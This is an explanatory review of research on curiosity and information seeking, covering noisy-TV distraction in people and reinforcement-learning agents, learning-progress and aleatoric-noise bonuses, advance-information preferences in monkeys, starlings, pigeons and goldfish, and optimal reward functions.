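Suppose someone has made 200 clicks, of which 100 were spread evenly over the random region and 20 led to the fourth image on the path. Each random image accounts for 1 in 100 observations and has a novelty of 6.6 bits, while the image on the path accounts for 1 in 10 and has a novelty of 3.3 bits. These values would be the same after ten times as many clicks in the same proportions. In the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, which had no random region, the rarest images were near the goal, so novelty seeking helped people find it. When the rarest images were in the random region and did not lead to the goal, novelty seeking became a distraction.

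Everyone still collected five prizes, so exploring took time and clicks but lost them no money. Like the study of monkeys that looked at new patterns for the same juice, this experiment does not show how much reward people would give up to explore. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that penalties on time or actions might change the behaviour. They also excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of actions. Three of the four had already found the largest prize. If these people were exploring, the published results understate how persistent the attraction can be.

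The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters. The researchers describe it as a summary of thousands of choices rather than a formal theory of how people think, and they cannot say with confidence that it reflects the real mental process. They compare the random region to social media, where people keep scrolling to find new videos, but the experiment did not test social media use.

### People also notice when they stop improving

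Other experiments suggest that people can recognise when there is nothing to learn. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 382 people guessed which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. The monsters came in four families. In the easiest, one visible feature determined the answer. The second added an irrelevant feature, and the third required people to combine two features. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, people chose freely among them for 250 rounds.

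The researchers described the appeal of family $i$ as a weighted sum,

$$U_i = w_{\text{PC}} \, \text{PC}_i + w_{\text{LP}} \, \text{LP}_i,$$

where PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family, and LP, for learning progress, is the change in that share from the earlier to the later part of those rounds. Someone who has guessed half the answers correctly in both the third and the fourth family cannot tell from the scores alone which of them is worth more practice. But only in the third can practice bring a lasting improvement. For more than 70% of people, the sum explained their choices better than either part alone. Among those guided mainly by learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low scores.

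Even so, participants with a learning goal spent 36.9% of their free choices on the random family, more than on any other. The researchers had told this group, about half the participants, to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. Those without a learning goal spent 23.4% of their choices on the random family, slightly less than an even split would give. Perhaps the instruction led people to practise whatever they were doing worst at, which makes sense only if everything can be learned.

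In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) separated the decision to leave an activity from the choice of the next one. Their 55 participants guessed where three characters would reappear from behind a hedge. One character's position varied widely around an average that rarely moved, another's stayed close to an average that often moved, and the third was in between. People tended to leave a character when their predictions stopped improving. When choosing the next character, they favoured both the one they had seen less and the one that promised more progress, although novelty mattered less over time. They liked the noisiest character least. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that both motives also guided 102 young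 children in a similar game.

People may therefore use both novelty and progress, and the task may determine which has more influence. In the experiments with monsters and hidden characters, people made a prediction and immediately learned whether it was right, so they could notice when they had stopped improving. Those who clicked through the random region made no explicit predictions. They also had 50 different images to see and, in two of the three groups, the hope of a larger prize. To test this explanation, researchers could ask people in the random region to guess each image before it appears, then tell them whether they were right.

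### Subtracting the noise an agent expects

Acetylcholine is a signalling chemical in the brain involved in attention, learning and memory. In papers from 2003 and 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that it signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of the brain's predictions. A commuter whose bus is always between two and ten minutes late has expected uncertainty. If the bus doesn't come for three days, something has probably changed. Yu and Dayan linked this unexpected uncertainty to another chemical, noradrenaline. On their account, when acetylcholine is high, the brain relies less on its predictions and more on its senses. This fits evidence that acetylcholine strengthens sensory input and inhibits feedback connections.

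Mavor-Parker and colleagues make the proposal more specific. Expected uncertainty can come from ignorance, which more experience would reduce, or from randomness, which it would not. They suggest that acetylcholine signals only the randomness, and that a curious brain could use this signal to ignore errors it has no way of correcting. Their aleatoric mapping agents apply the same idea ("aleatoric" means due to chance). The agent's model predicts both the next observation and how far that prediction is likely to be off. The bonus is the actual squared error minus the error the agent expected:

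$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left[ (s_j - \hat{s}_j)^2 - \eta \, \hat{\sigma}_j^2 \right].$$

Here $s_j$ is one of the $D$ numbers that make up the next observation, $\hat{s}_j$ is its predicted value, $\hat{\sigma}_j^2$ is the predicted variance and $\eta$ sets how much of it to subtract. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\frac{(s_j - \hat{s}_j)^2}{2\hat{\sigma}_j^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat{\sigma}_j^2.$$

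A larger predicted variance lowers the first term but raises the second. The total is smallest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error. For a pixel of static, both settle at 0.25, and with $\eta = 1$ the bonus is zero. In a new room, where the agent predicts a squared error of 0.05 but gets 0.25, the bonus is 0.20.

In a small grid world with four or six rooms, an ordinary curious agent visited far fewer places when one of its actions filled about half of its view with random values. The same action had almost no effect on the aleatoric mapping agent. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the aleatoric mapping agent scored higher than all three rival methods, including random network distillation, when an action brought up photographs. Without the photographs, random network distillation did better.

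The method could go wrong because the training rule teaches the agent how large its errors usually are, whatever their cause. If the agent's model is too simple to predict a complicated but regular machine, the errors there will persist, and the agent may come to treat the machine as random, like static. It would then ignore something that a better model could learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the part of the error due to chance, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where an exploring agent most needs them.

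Escaping noise does not always improve the task score. In Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks in a maze, a curious agent kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite because it could not predict when the dynamite would explode or where the banks would reappear. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car by chance, which earned it points. When the predicted noise was subtracted from its curiosity reward, the agent covered more of the maze but scored worse.

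Mavor-Parker and colleagues also propose an experiment on mice in a virtual corridor with two reward zones. Responding in one zone would always move the mouse to the same place, while responding in the other would move it to a random place. If acetylcholine signals randomness, its level should fall in the predictable zone as the mouse learns but stay high in the random one. If it signals ignorance, it should eventually fall in both. Neither result would show whether the signal restrains curiosity. Testing that would require blocking acetylcholine and seeing whether the animal spends more time with things it cannot predict, as the agent does without the variance term.

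### Rewarding improvement

Another remedy rewards the agent only when its predictions get better. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, is a recent version inspired by the findings of Ten and colleagues. The agent updates its predictive model at regular intervals. A second network, the error model $g$, learns how large the errors of the previous version were, on average, after a given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The bonus compares that average with the error of the current version:

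$$r_{\text{bonus}} = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_{\text{now}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $g$ estimates the logarithm of the old one. If the error in a new room falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the bonus is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. For static, the error averages 0.25 before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. The logarithm rewards proportional improvement, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 earns as much.

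Comparing with an average error avoids a problem with keeping the old model and comparing it with the new one on the same observation. The old model can be closer to a particular outcome by luck, which could make the bonus negative even though the agent had learned something. Under simplifying assumptions, including noise that follows a bell curve of constant width, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that the bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least proportional to it. This does not guarantee that a larger gain always earns a larger bonus.

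In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random, the bonus for both kinds reached zero after about 150 training steps. With aleatoric mapping, this took about 400 steps, and the two kinds received different bonuses in the meantime. Its developers also compared several methods on a simulated car in a valley, measuring how many of the possible combinations of position and speed each agent reached. An extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

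| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictive models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring's exploration fell the least when noise was added, but several rival methods explored more when there was no noise. In the noisy version, its lead over disagreement was small compared with the variation among its five runs. In Atari games with and without a noisy action, it earned the most task reward in four of six comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million.

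A bonus for progress can also make an agent give up too early on skills that take a long time to show any improvement. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) propose in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* that people may also follow latent progress, which they infer from what they know about their actions and the environment before their performance changes. The bonus in Learning Progress Monitoring depends on measured errors, so it would miss latent progress.

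Researchers also disagree about how to reward an agent when its predictions get worse. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that the usual formula, which gives a negative bonus in this case, may be suboptimal. They propose rewarding the size of the change in either direction. If someone rearranges a familiar room, the agent's errors rise, and a negative bonus drives it away just when there is something new to learn. An absolute value would keep it there, but would also reward the agent for forgetting the room and relearning it, whereas under the usual formula the loss from forgetting cancels the gain from relearning. Random fluctuations in error would also earn a bonus, unless the agent averaged its errors over enough observations.

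### When the best policy still misses evidence

Some failures remain even if an agent can recognise noise perfectly. In the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues, the agent must choose between inspecting the alarm and playing with a random display whose rule it knows. They judge a policy by whether its observations could be used to reproduce what another policy would have seen. An agent that inspected the alarm can imitate the display by generating random digits, but one that played with the display cannot reconstruct the inspection result. While the alarm is silent, no way of guessing that result does better than a coin toss in the worst case.

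Surprise and count bonuses favour play, as explained earlier. So does a bonus for empowerment, the influence an agent's actions have on what it later observes. During play, the agent's buttons control one of two digits on the display, which gives it one bit of empowerment at every display step. Inspection turns the display off and ends that influence, so every policy that maximises empowerment skips inspection, whether the bonus is discounted or averaged over time.

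Rewarding information gain leads an agent to inspect if later gains count for less or if the total covers a fixed number of steps. Without discounting or a time limit, all policies tie at two bits. Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of one half that the alarm never rings, with each possible delay half as likely as the one before. If the alarm stays silent through its first ten chances to ring, the probability that it will still ring is only about 0.1%. Silence never completely rules out a later alarm, but an agent that waits without inspecting gains almost all the information on average and, in the limit, all of it, so it can earn the maximum bonus.

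Bonuses for changes in belief can also favour learning in small steps. Suppose there are four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One option reveals all four at once, while the other reveals three, one after another, and never the fourth. If the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible combinations, the full answer earns

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16}\right) + 15 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 1.875.$$

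Each bit revealed separately earns 1, so the incomplete answer earns 3. Information gain ranks the answers correctly, giving 4 bits to the complete answer and 3 to the incomplete one, because the gains from successive steps add up to the gain from learning the same thing at once.

Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain works when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each one a nonzero probability. The result extends to other bonuses that add up to the change in a suitable score of the agent's beliefs, such as a score based on the squares of the probabilities. With infinitely many worlds, further conditions are necessary, because an error that is negligible on average can remain large in some worlds.

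For the general case, they construct a score that directly measures how well a policy's observations can reproduce those of other policies. It needs no assumption about the number of worlds, but there is no general method for computing it. No score can make complete exploration possible in every environment. For example, if the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and every later observation is blank, the agent has to choose which bit to learn and can never find out the other.

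## The price animals put on advance information

The people and agents in the experiments on noise could learn how an environment worked, and that knowledge may be useful later. Animals also seek advance information that they cannot use to change the outcome, which researchers call non-instrumental information. For example, a monkey about to get a drink will choose to find out in advance how large it will be. Because this information brings no extra reward, the amount of reward an animal gives up for it measures how strong the animal's drive to seek it is.

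### Neurons that respond to news as to a reward

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two monkeys choose between two coloured targets. Either choice led, a few seconds later, to a large or a small drink of water with equal probability. In the meantime the monkeys saw a shape, which indicated the size of the drink after one colour but was random after the other. Within days, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

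In a second version of the task, a later cue always revealed the size of the water reward well before it arrived, so the monkeys were choosing only between learning the size at once and learning it after a delay. They still preferred to learn at once, which suggests they didn't want the information just to get ready to drink. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched their choices.

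The researchers also recorded from 47 cells they took to be dopamine neurons. These cells typically fired more at a cue for a large drink and less at a cue for a small one, as expected from the theory of reward prediction errors. But they also responded to the coloured targets, before the monkey had learned anything about the drink. On trials with only one target, the informative colour excited them more than the other colour did.

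The same theory can explain this if news counts as a reward. Suppose the drink is worth $V$ on average, the news is worth a further $w$, and the monkey expects news on half the trials. Before a target appears, it expects $V + w/2$. The errors at the two targets are then

$$\delta_{\text{informative}} = (V + w) - \left(V + \tfrac{w}{2}\right) = +\tfrac{w}{2}, \qquad \delta_{\text{random}} = V - \left(V + \tfrac{w}{2}\right) = -\tfrac{w}{2}.$$

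The water cancels out, leaving an information prediction error, which is the difference between the information the monkey now expects and the information it expected a moment earlier. The neurons distinguished the targets more sharply in the monkey with the stronger preference for advance information. In the other monkey, the distinction was sharper on days when it chose advance information more often.

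In 2011, the same two researchers reported the opposite signal in the lateral habenula, which inhibits dopamine neurons. Some neurons there fired more when a monkey was going to get less juice or less information than it had predicted.

These responses occur when the animal's prospects change, but a different group of neurons is active beforehand. *A neural network for information seeking* (White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, 2019) reports these neurons in connected parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) reports that when a monkey is unsure what reward it will get and expects to find out, their activity climbs until the information is due and then falls. The activity stays low if the reward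 is certain or no information is coming.

This activity rose just before the monkey looked towards an object associated with advance information, and silencing the relevant parts of the basal ganglia impaired these eye movements. The activity had no comparable link with looking for the reward itself. The brain therefore seems to predict information and reward separately, at least in part, even though dopamine neurons respond to both.

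### What people and monkeys will pay

*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured how much advance information was worth, in reward, to 565 people and four monkeys. People chose between two offers, each shown as four stacks of coins, and won one stack at random from the offer they chose. The colour of an offer showed whether they would find out straight away which stack they had won. Monkeys played a similar game for juice.

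People picked the informative offer 69% of the time. On average, an uninformative offer had to pay about 1 cent more, or 17% of the average offer, before they chose it equally often. One monkey gave up 0.048 ml of juice for advance information, or 16% of its average offer.

The price rose with uncertainty. People paid 1.06 cents on average when the stacks differed and 0.72 cents when they were all the same height and there was nothing to find out. The researchers suggest that some people may have paid even then to confirm that the money was coming. Confusion about the rules is a less likely explanation, because people who correctly reported what the colours meant behaved in the same way.

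The experiment used two kinds of gamble to distinguish between several measures of uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10 cents.

| Gamble | Range | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 10 cents | 5.0 cents | 1.0 bit |
| 0 (25%), 5 (50%) or 10 (25%) | 10 cents | 3.5 cents | 1.5 bits |

Entropy is the average surprise, which here equals the expected information gain from learning the result. An agent that earned a bonus for each bit would prefer news about the second gamble. People and monkeys placed more value on news about the first, and standard deviation explained their choices better than range or entropy did. They seem to have cared about how much reward was at stake, which entropy doesn't measure.

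Three monkeys also gave up more for earlier news. A clock on each offer showed them when the news and the juice would arrive. A separate group of 210 people valued early news more than late news on average, but the effect was statistically clear in only 21% of them.

A preference for risk does not explain these results. Most of the people avoided risky offers and most of the monkeys sought them, yet both groups valued advance information more when an offer was risky.

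Bromberg-Martin and colleagues then looked for where the brain combines the two kinds of value. They recorded from 375 neurons in the lateral habenula and 294 in the pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia that sends signals to the habenula. A typical pallidal neuron combined only some features of an offer. For example, one responded to the news, its timing and the uncertainty it would resolve, but not to the amount of juice. Many habenula neurons combined all of these features and fired less when the whole offer was worth more to the monkey.

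Chance variations in this habenula signal predicted which offer the monkey would choose. Passing a weak electric current through the habenula also changed choices, as if the offer had become less valuable. The habenula therefore influences the decision as well as responding to disappointing outcomes afterwards.

The drive for advance information is limited because enough juice can outweigh it, much as the bonus weight limits what an artificial agent will sacrifice. The people in this experiment gave up only 17%, a small loss, while some birds give up far more.

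### Birds that choose less food

In the suboptimal choice task, which Thomas Zentall and his collaborators developed with pigeons, a hungry bird pecks one of two keys and then waits ten seconds. One option brings food 20% of the time, and a coloured light signals the outcome at the start of the wait. The other brings food 50% of the time, but its lights don't predict the outcome. The bird cannot use the signal to shorten the wait or change the outcome, so choosing the signalled option only gets it less food on average.

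Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik gave six wild-caught starlings this choice in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015). After ten days of training, the birds chose the announced option 99.9% of the time. The researchers then lowered that option's chance of food in steps, while keeping the unannounced option's at 50%.

| Chance of food in the announced option | Choices of the announced option | Food lost compared with always choosing the other |
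|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 15% | Almost all | 70% |
| 10% | Almost all | 80% |
| 5% | About 75% | About 67.5% |
| 0% | Almost none | Almost none |

At 5%, the birds varied so much that their average preference was not reliably different from chance.

The starlings had learned what the lights meant. When they could choose directly between lights, on more than 80% of trials they preferred the light that signaled certain food to those that signaled a 50% chance of food. They chose the light that signaled no food only about 5% of the time.

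The birds' preference depended on when the announcement came. In a second experiment, birds that got it at the start of the ten seconds chose the option with the announcement about 98% of the time, while birds that got it at the end almost never did.

Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, found a similar indifference to lost food in ten pigeons. One option signalled the outcome in advance, with a coloured light if food was coming and a dark chamber if it was not. When both options had a 50% chance of food, the pigeons chose the signalled one 89% of the time. They still chose it 87% of the time when its chance of food was 25%, and 80% when it was 12.5%.

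The starlings' 60% isn't directly comparable with the 17% that people paid, because 17% is the point at which people were indifferent, whereas the starlings' choices show only that they would give up at least 60%. The birds were also hungry and made up to 140 choices a day. Still, the comparison suggests that whatever limited how much people and monkeys would give up for advance information was weak or absent in these birds.

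### A foraging rule in a place where it fails

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the starlings follow a rule that works well in the wild. A predator stops chasing prey once it can see that the prey will escape, so in nature bad news saves time. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait out the ten seconds even after bad news.

The value of the saved time depends on how soon the bird can find something else. Suppose it searches for $s$ seconds on average before meeting its next prey, and a full chase lasts 10 seconds. It catches the unannounced kind of prey half the time, and every chase takes the full 10 seconds. It catches the announced kind only a fifth of the time, but it knows immediately when a chase will fail and leaves. It therefore spends 10 seconds on one encounter in five and no time on the others, an average of 2 seconds. Ignoring the time it takes to eat, the meals per second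 are

$$R_{\text{unannounced}} = \frac{0.5}{s + 10}, \qquad R_{\text{announced}} = \frac{0.2}{s + 2}.$$

If the bird can leave, the announced kind is better when $0.2(s + 10) > 0.5(s + 2)$, that is, when $s$ is below about 3.3 seconds. If the bird cannot leave, the announced kind yields $0.2/(s+10)$, which is 60% less than the unannounced kind for any $s$.

| Search time | Unannounced, meals per minute | Announced, free to leave | Announced, must wait |
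|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.3 s | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| 10 s | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 25 s | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Where prey is plentiful, a wild bird that prefers prey signaled in advance eats 20% more. A caged bird with the same preference loses 60% of its food. The drive is miscalibrated for the cage, even though nothing in the bird is malfunctioning.

The bottom row is a problem for this explanation. The starlings had a 25-second gap between trials, so the unannounced option would have been better even if they had been free to leave. At lower chances of food, prey would have to be still more plentiful for the announced option to be better. The limit falls from 3.3 seconds to 1.25 seconds when that option's chance of food is 10%, and to about 0.6 seconds when it is 5%.

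To explain the birds' choices, Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore have to assume that they ignore search time as well as the wait after bad news. The two options are then worth

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 \times 10} = 0.10 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.5}{10} = 0.05$$

meals per second. The announced option looks twice as good, and its chance of food cancels out, so a cut from 20% to 10% makes no difference. This matches what the starlings did down to 10%, though not their wavering at 5%. It also explains why they rejected news that came at the end of the wait. Such news would save a forager no time, so the announced option would be worth only $0.2/10 = 0.02$.

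The researchers suggest that animals may ignore search time because they judge a signal by comparing the food it predicts with the food available in their surroundings as a whole. Search time affects both options equally, so it drops out of the comparison. The researchers also note that wild birds usually meet one prey at a time and must decide whether to pursue it or move on. Consistent with this, how quickly a starling responded to each option alone predicted which it would choose when both were available.

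A wild bird with this rule would still lose food whenever it had to choose between two such prey when prey were scarce. The evolutionary argument therefore depends on such choices being rare. A direct test would let starlings end a trial after bad news and vary the gap between trials. Their usual preference would then earn them more food with a 2-second gap, but still less with a 25-second gap. At the longer gap, a bird that took search time into account would switch to the other option.

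*On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos, 2024) tested the foraging account in another way. Seven pigeons always got food after either a short or a long delay, and one option signalled which delay was coming. A forager that can turn down long waits gains more from knowing the delay in advance when the two delays differ more, so under the foraging account, preference for the informative option should grow with that difference.

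| The two possible delays | Standard deviation | Choices of the announced option |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 s and 12.5 s | 0 s | 47% at the start, 53% at the end |
| 10 s and 15 s | 2.5 s | 74% |
| 7.5 s and 17.5 s | 5 s | 78% |
| 5 s and 20 s | 7.5 s | 88% |

Macías and colleagues contrast this with the idea that animals value information for its own sake, which they take to predict the same preference however much the delays differ. That follows if animals value information by the number of bits, because learning which of two equally likely delays to expect always provides one bit. But the people and monkeys in the coin and juice experiments valued information more when the possible rewards were further apart, and the pigeons' possible delays also moved further apart. The pigeons' choices therefore fit both the foraging account and a drive for information that grows with the difference between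 the possible outcomes.

### Good news or less uncertainty?

Two older explanations date from the 1950s. In 1952, L. Benjamin Wyckoff reported that pigeons learned to step on a pedal that revealed whether pecking a key could currently bring food, even though the pedal did not affect the food. He later suggested that good news attracts an animal more than bad news repels it. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed instead that animals value reducing uncertainty.

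Smith and colleagues defend a version of the good-news explanation. A light that reliably precedes food becomes rewarding in itself, an effect called conditioned reinforcement, while a signal for no food does little to discourage the bird. On this view, a pigeon compares the best signal each option can produce and largely ignores how often that signal appears. In a model they fitted to the pigeons' choices, doubling the value of an option's signal multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 13, while halving the food divided the odds by only about 1.5.

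We can calculate how much the birds must overvalue good news. Let the value of a signal be the chance of food it indicates, raised to a power $k$. The announced option signals certain food with probability $p$ and otherwise gives a signal with no value, so its value is $p \times 1^k = p$. The unannounced option has a value of $0.5^k$.

With $k = 1$, the bird has no bias towards good news, and two options that both give a reward 50% of the time are equally attractive. Squaring the unannounced option's probability, as early theorists proposed, reduces its value to 0.25. The bird then chooses the announced option if it also gives a reward 50% of the time, but not if it does so only 20% of the time. Cubing reduces the value to 0.125, which explains the choice at 20% but not at 10%. Explaining the starlings' choices at 10% requires $k$ to be above 3.3. A mild bias towards good news can therefore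 explain a preference for the announced option when both options give rewards equally often. Choosing it when it gives rewards less often requires either an extreme bias or, as Smith and colleagues suggest, a near disregard for how rarely the good news comes.

One of their experiments helps to separate the explanations by raising the chance of food from the unannounced option from 50% to 75% and then to 100%, while the announced option stayed at 50%. At 100%, the bird is never uncertain during the wait with either option, and the unannounced option gives twice as much food. A pigeon that merely dislikes uncertainty should therefore choose the unannounced option. A pigeon that compares the options' best signals should be indifferent, because both now indicate certain food. The foraging rule also predicts indifference, since both options are worth 0.10 meals per second under that rule.

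The pigeons chose the announced option 79% of the time when the other option gave food on 75% of trials, and still chose it 67% of the time when the other gave food on every trial. Smith and colleagues attribute the remaining preference to the birds' long earlier training. In a previous experiment by Smith and Zentall, pigeons were indifferent when the other option always gave food. Both results count against a dislike of uncertainty as the pigeons' only motive. A bird that enjoyed finding things out might still choose the announced option, but its enjoyment would exactly offset the loss of half its food only by coincidence.

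The good-news explanation and the foraging rule are harder to tell apart. Smith and colleagues note that pigeons still strongly preferred an announced option when its good-news signal was only 80% reliable, which they see as a problem for an explanation based on time spent in uncertainty. But if the bad-news signal was still reliable, a forager could have used it to leave, so the result is compatible with the foraging rule.

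Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the good-news signal for one group of starlings. A light came on when no food was coming, and the key went dark when food was coming. These birds at first preferred the option without advance information, but they slowly switched and ended up choosing the informative one 98% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that a conspicuous good-news signal causes the preference. But the dark key predicted food perfectly, so the birds may have learned to treat it as good news, which would also explain why they switched slowly.

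Pigeons and rats may value advance information differently. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) report in their review *To know or not to know?* that rats preferred the option whose outcome was announced in advance even without a conspicuous signal for food, whereas pigeons showed no interest in signals that clearly indicated only bad outcomes. If the pigeons disliked uncertainty, they should have valued those signals too. They also note that rats, unlike pigeons and starlings, give up the announced option when choosing it means losing too much food, which the original foraging model could not explain.

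People may find good news attractive because it lets them savour a reward, or look forward to it. *The value of what's to come* reports brain-imaging evidence that anticipation has a value separate from that of the reward itself. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, followed the predicted rise and fall of this value during the wait. Midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons responded when advance news changed the value. Savouring also explains why early news is better, since it leaves more time to look forward to the reward. News at the end of the wait leaves no time for this, so the starlings' rejection of late news fits both savouring and the foraging rule.

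The evidence that uncertainty matters is better for primates. People and monkeys valued news more when the result was less certain, whatever their attitude to risk. But Bromberg-Martin and Monosov conclude that there is more than one motive. In one experiment they review, some people sought news mainly when they were uncertain, others mainly when they expected a good result, and others for both reasons.

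### Goldfish and well-fed pigeons

If ordinary conditioning is enough to make advance information attractive, any animal that learns to associate signals with food should prefer it. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in eight goldfish, which chose between two options by swimming to one side of a tank or the other. Both options gave a 50% chance of food after 5 seconds, but only one signalled the outcome in advance. Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish showed no overall preference. When only one option was available, they swam more slowly to the informative option than to the uninformative one.

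The goldfish could tell the signals apart, since they stayed near the feeder when food was certain or possible and swam away when the signal indicated none. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that conditioning alone does not produce a preference for advance information in goldfish, and that some birds and mammals may have evolved a separate drive to reduce uncertainty.

Another of their results weakens that conclusion. When the fish could choose directly between signals, they were indifferent between the signal for certain food and the signal for a 50% chance, but avoided the signal for no food. Because good news attracted these fish no more than an uncertain signal did, and bad news put them off, the good-news explanation would also predict no preference for the announced option, or perhaps a slight reluctance to choose it, which is close to what happened. The experiment shows that goldfish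 can learn what signals mean without becoming attracted to advance news, but not that a special drive is needed to explain the choices of pigeons and starlings.

The result also fits poorly with the foraging rule, because the fish left after bad news but still didn't prefer the option that provided it. The researchers suggest that the rule may never have evolved in goldfish, whose relatives mostly suck up food or scavenge instead of chasing prey. They acknowledge that 5 seconds may have been too short a wait for the news to matter, although it was long enough for monkeys.

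Researchers can also use hunger to separate an interest in information from an interest in food. Wittek, Sayin and colleagues (2024), in *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, trained 12 pigeons with three coloured keys. If a bird did not peck, each colour led to a 12-second wait and a one-in-three chance of food. Each peck at one colour shortened the wait by half a second. Each peck at another raised the chance of food by 1.5 percentage points. Each peck at the third let the bird learn the outcome half a second sooner, without changing when or whether food came.

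Hungry pigeons chose the shorter wait most often and the news least often. On trials with the news key, they pecked only seven or eight times, so they learned the outcome about 4 seconds before the end. After the researchers fed them back to their normal weight, the birds responded less to all three keys and showed no clear preference in any of the direct comparisons. Their pecking for news fell from 0.93 to 0.67 pecks per second, then rose to 1.36 when they were hungry again. If pigeons had wanted news for its own sake, it should have become relatively more attractive at normal weight, because food mattered less.

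This suggests that pigeons want news about food largely because they want the food. It does not settle which explanation is right, because all of them predict that hunger matters. To a bird that isn't hungry, a signal for food should be less rewarding, leaving a failed chase early should save less of value, and uncertainty about the next pellet should matter less. The birds also had to work for several seconds to get the news, whereas in the standard task a single peck brings it at once. Earlier experiments had found that even a short delay makes news less attractive. Repeating the refeeding experiment with the standard task would show whether well-fed pigeons still give up most of their food to learn about it early.

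## How strong the drive should be

A starling that gives up 60% of its food for early information has too strong a drive for its cage, but the same drive may have suited its ancestors. How strong a drive should be depends on the environments in which it will operate and how well the animal could learn without it.

### Evolution as a search over rewards

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg gave this idea a mathematical form in 2010. They asked what reward a learner should pursue if the aim is to raise something else, its fitness. For an animal, fitness is roughly its number of surviving offspring. For an agent, it can be the task reward. The optimal reward function is

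$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{env} \sim P}\left[F(\text{life of a learner that pursues } r \text{ in env})\right],$$

where $F$ measures fitness and $P$ says how common each environment is. As *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises the work, a search for $r^*$ in a simulated world of hunger and thirst found rewards that reflected both what the environments had in common and how the particular agent interacted with them.

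In the formula, $r^*$ need not be fitness itself. A learner with little foresight may end up fitter if it also pursues novelty. The agent in the earlier example compares only the next step's reward. It gets 0.5 per step at a known place and a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to a new one. Suppose it lives for 100 steps. In 60% of environments, the new place never yields any reward beyond the bonus. In 30%, it yields 2 per step from the tenth visit, like a nut that takes practice to open, and in 10%, it yields 2 per step from the fortieth. The table shows the reward the agent collects over its life, excluding the bonus.

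| Bonus weight | Visits before giving up | Never pays (60%) | Pays from 10th visit (30%) | Pays from 40th visit (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 1.6 | 10 | 45 | 182 | 45 | 86.1 |
| 4 | 63 | 18.5 | 182 | 122 | 77.9 |

Of these four weights, evolution would favour 1.6. But an animal with no bonus would do better in most environments, and one with a weight of 4 would do better in a tenth of environments. Someone who studied the animal only where the new place is never rewarding would conclude that its drive was too strong. A weight of 1 is worse than none, because the animal loses reward on three visits and always leaves too soon to learn anything.

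A planner that knew these odds would also average 86.1 without a bonus, by making ten visits and leaving if nothing had happened. The bonus makes up for the learner's lack of foresight, so a learner with more foresight needs a smaller bonus. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) note in *BAMDP Shaping* that Singh and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that the best reward depends on the learner as well as on its environments.

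Lidayan and colleagues also define the quantity that a curiosity bonus should approximate. The value of the information $h$ that an agent has gathered is the extra reward a perfect planner in state $s$ would expect because of it:

$$V_{\text{info}}(s, h) = V^*(s, h) - V^*(s, h_0),$$

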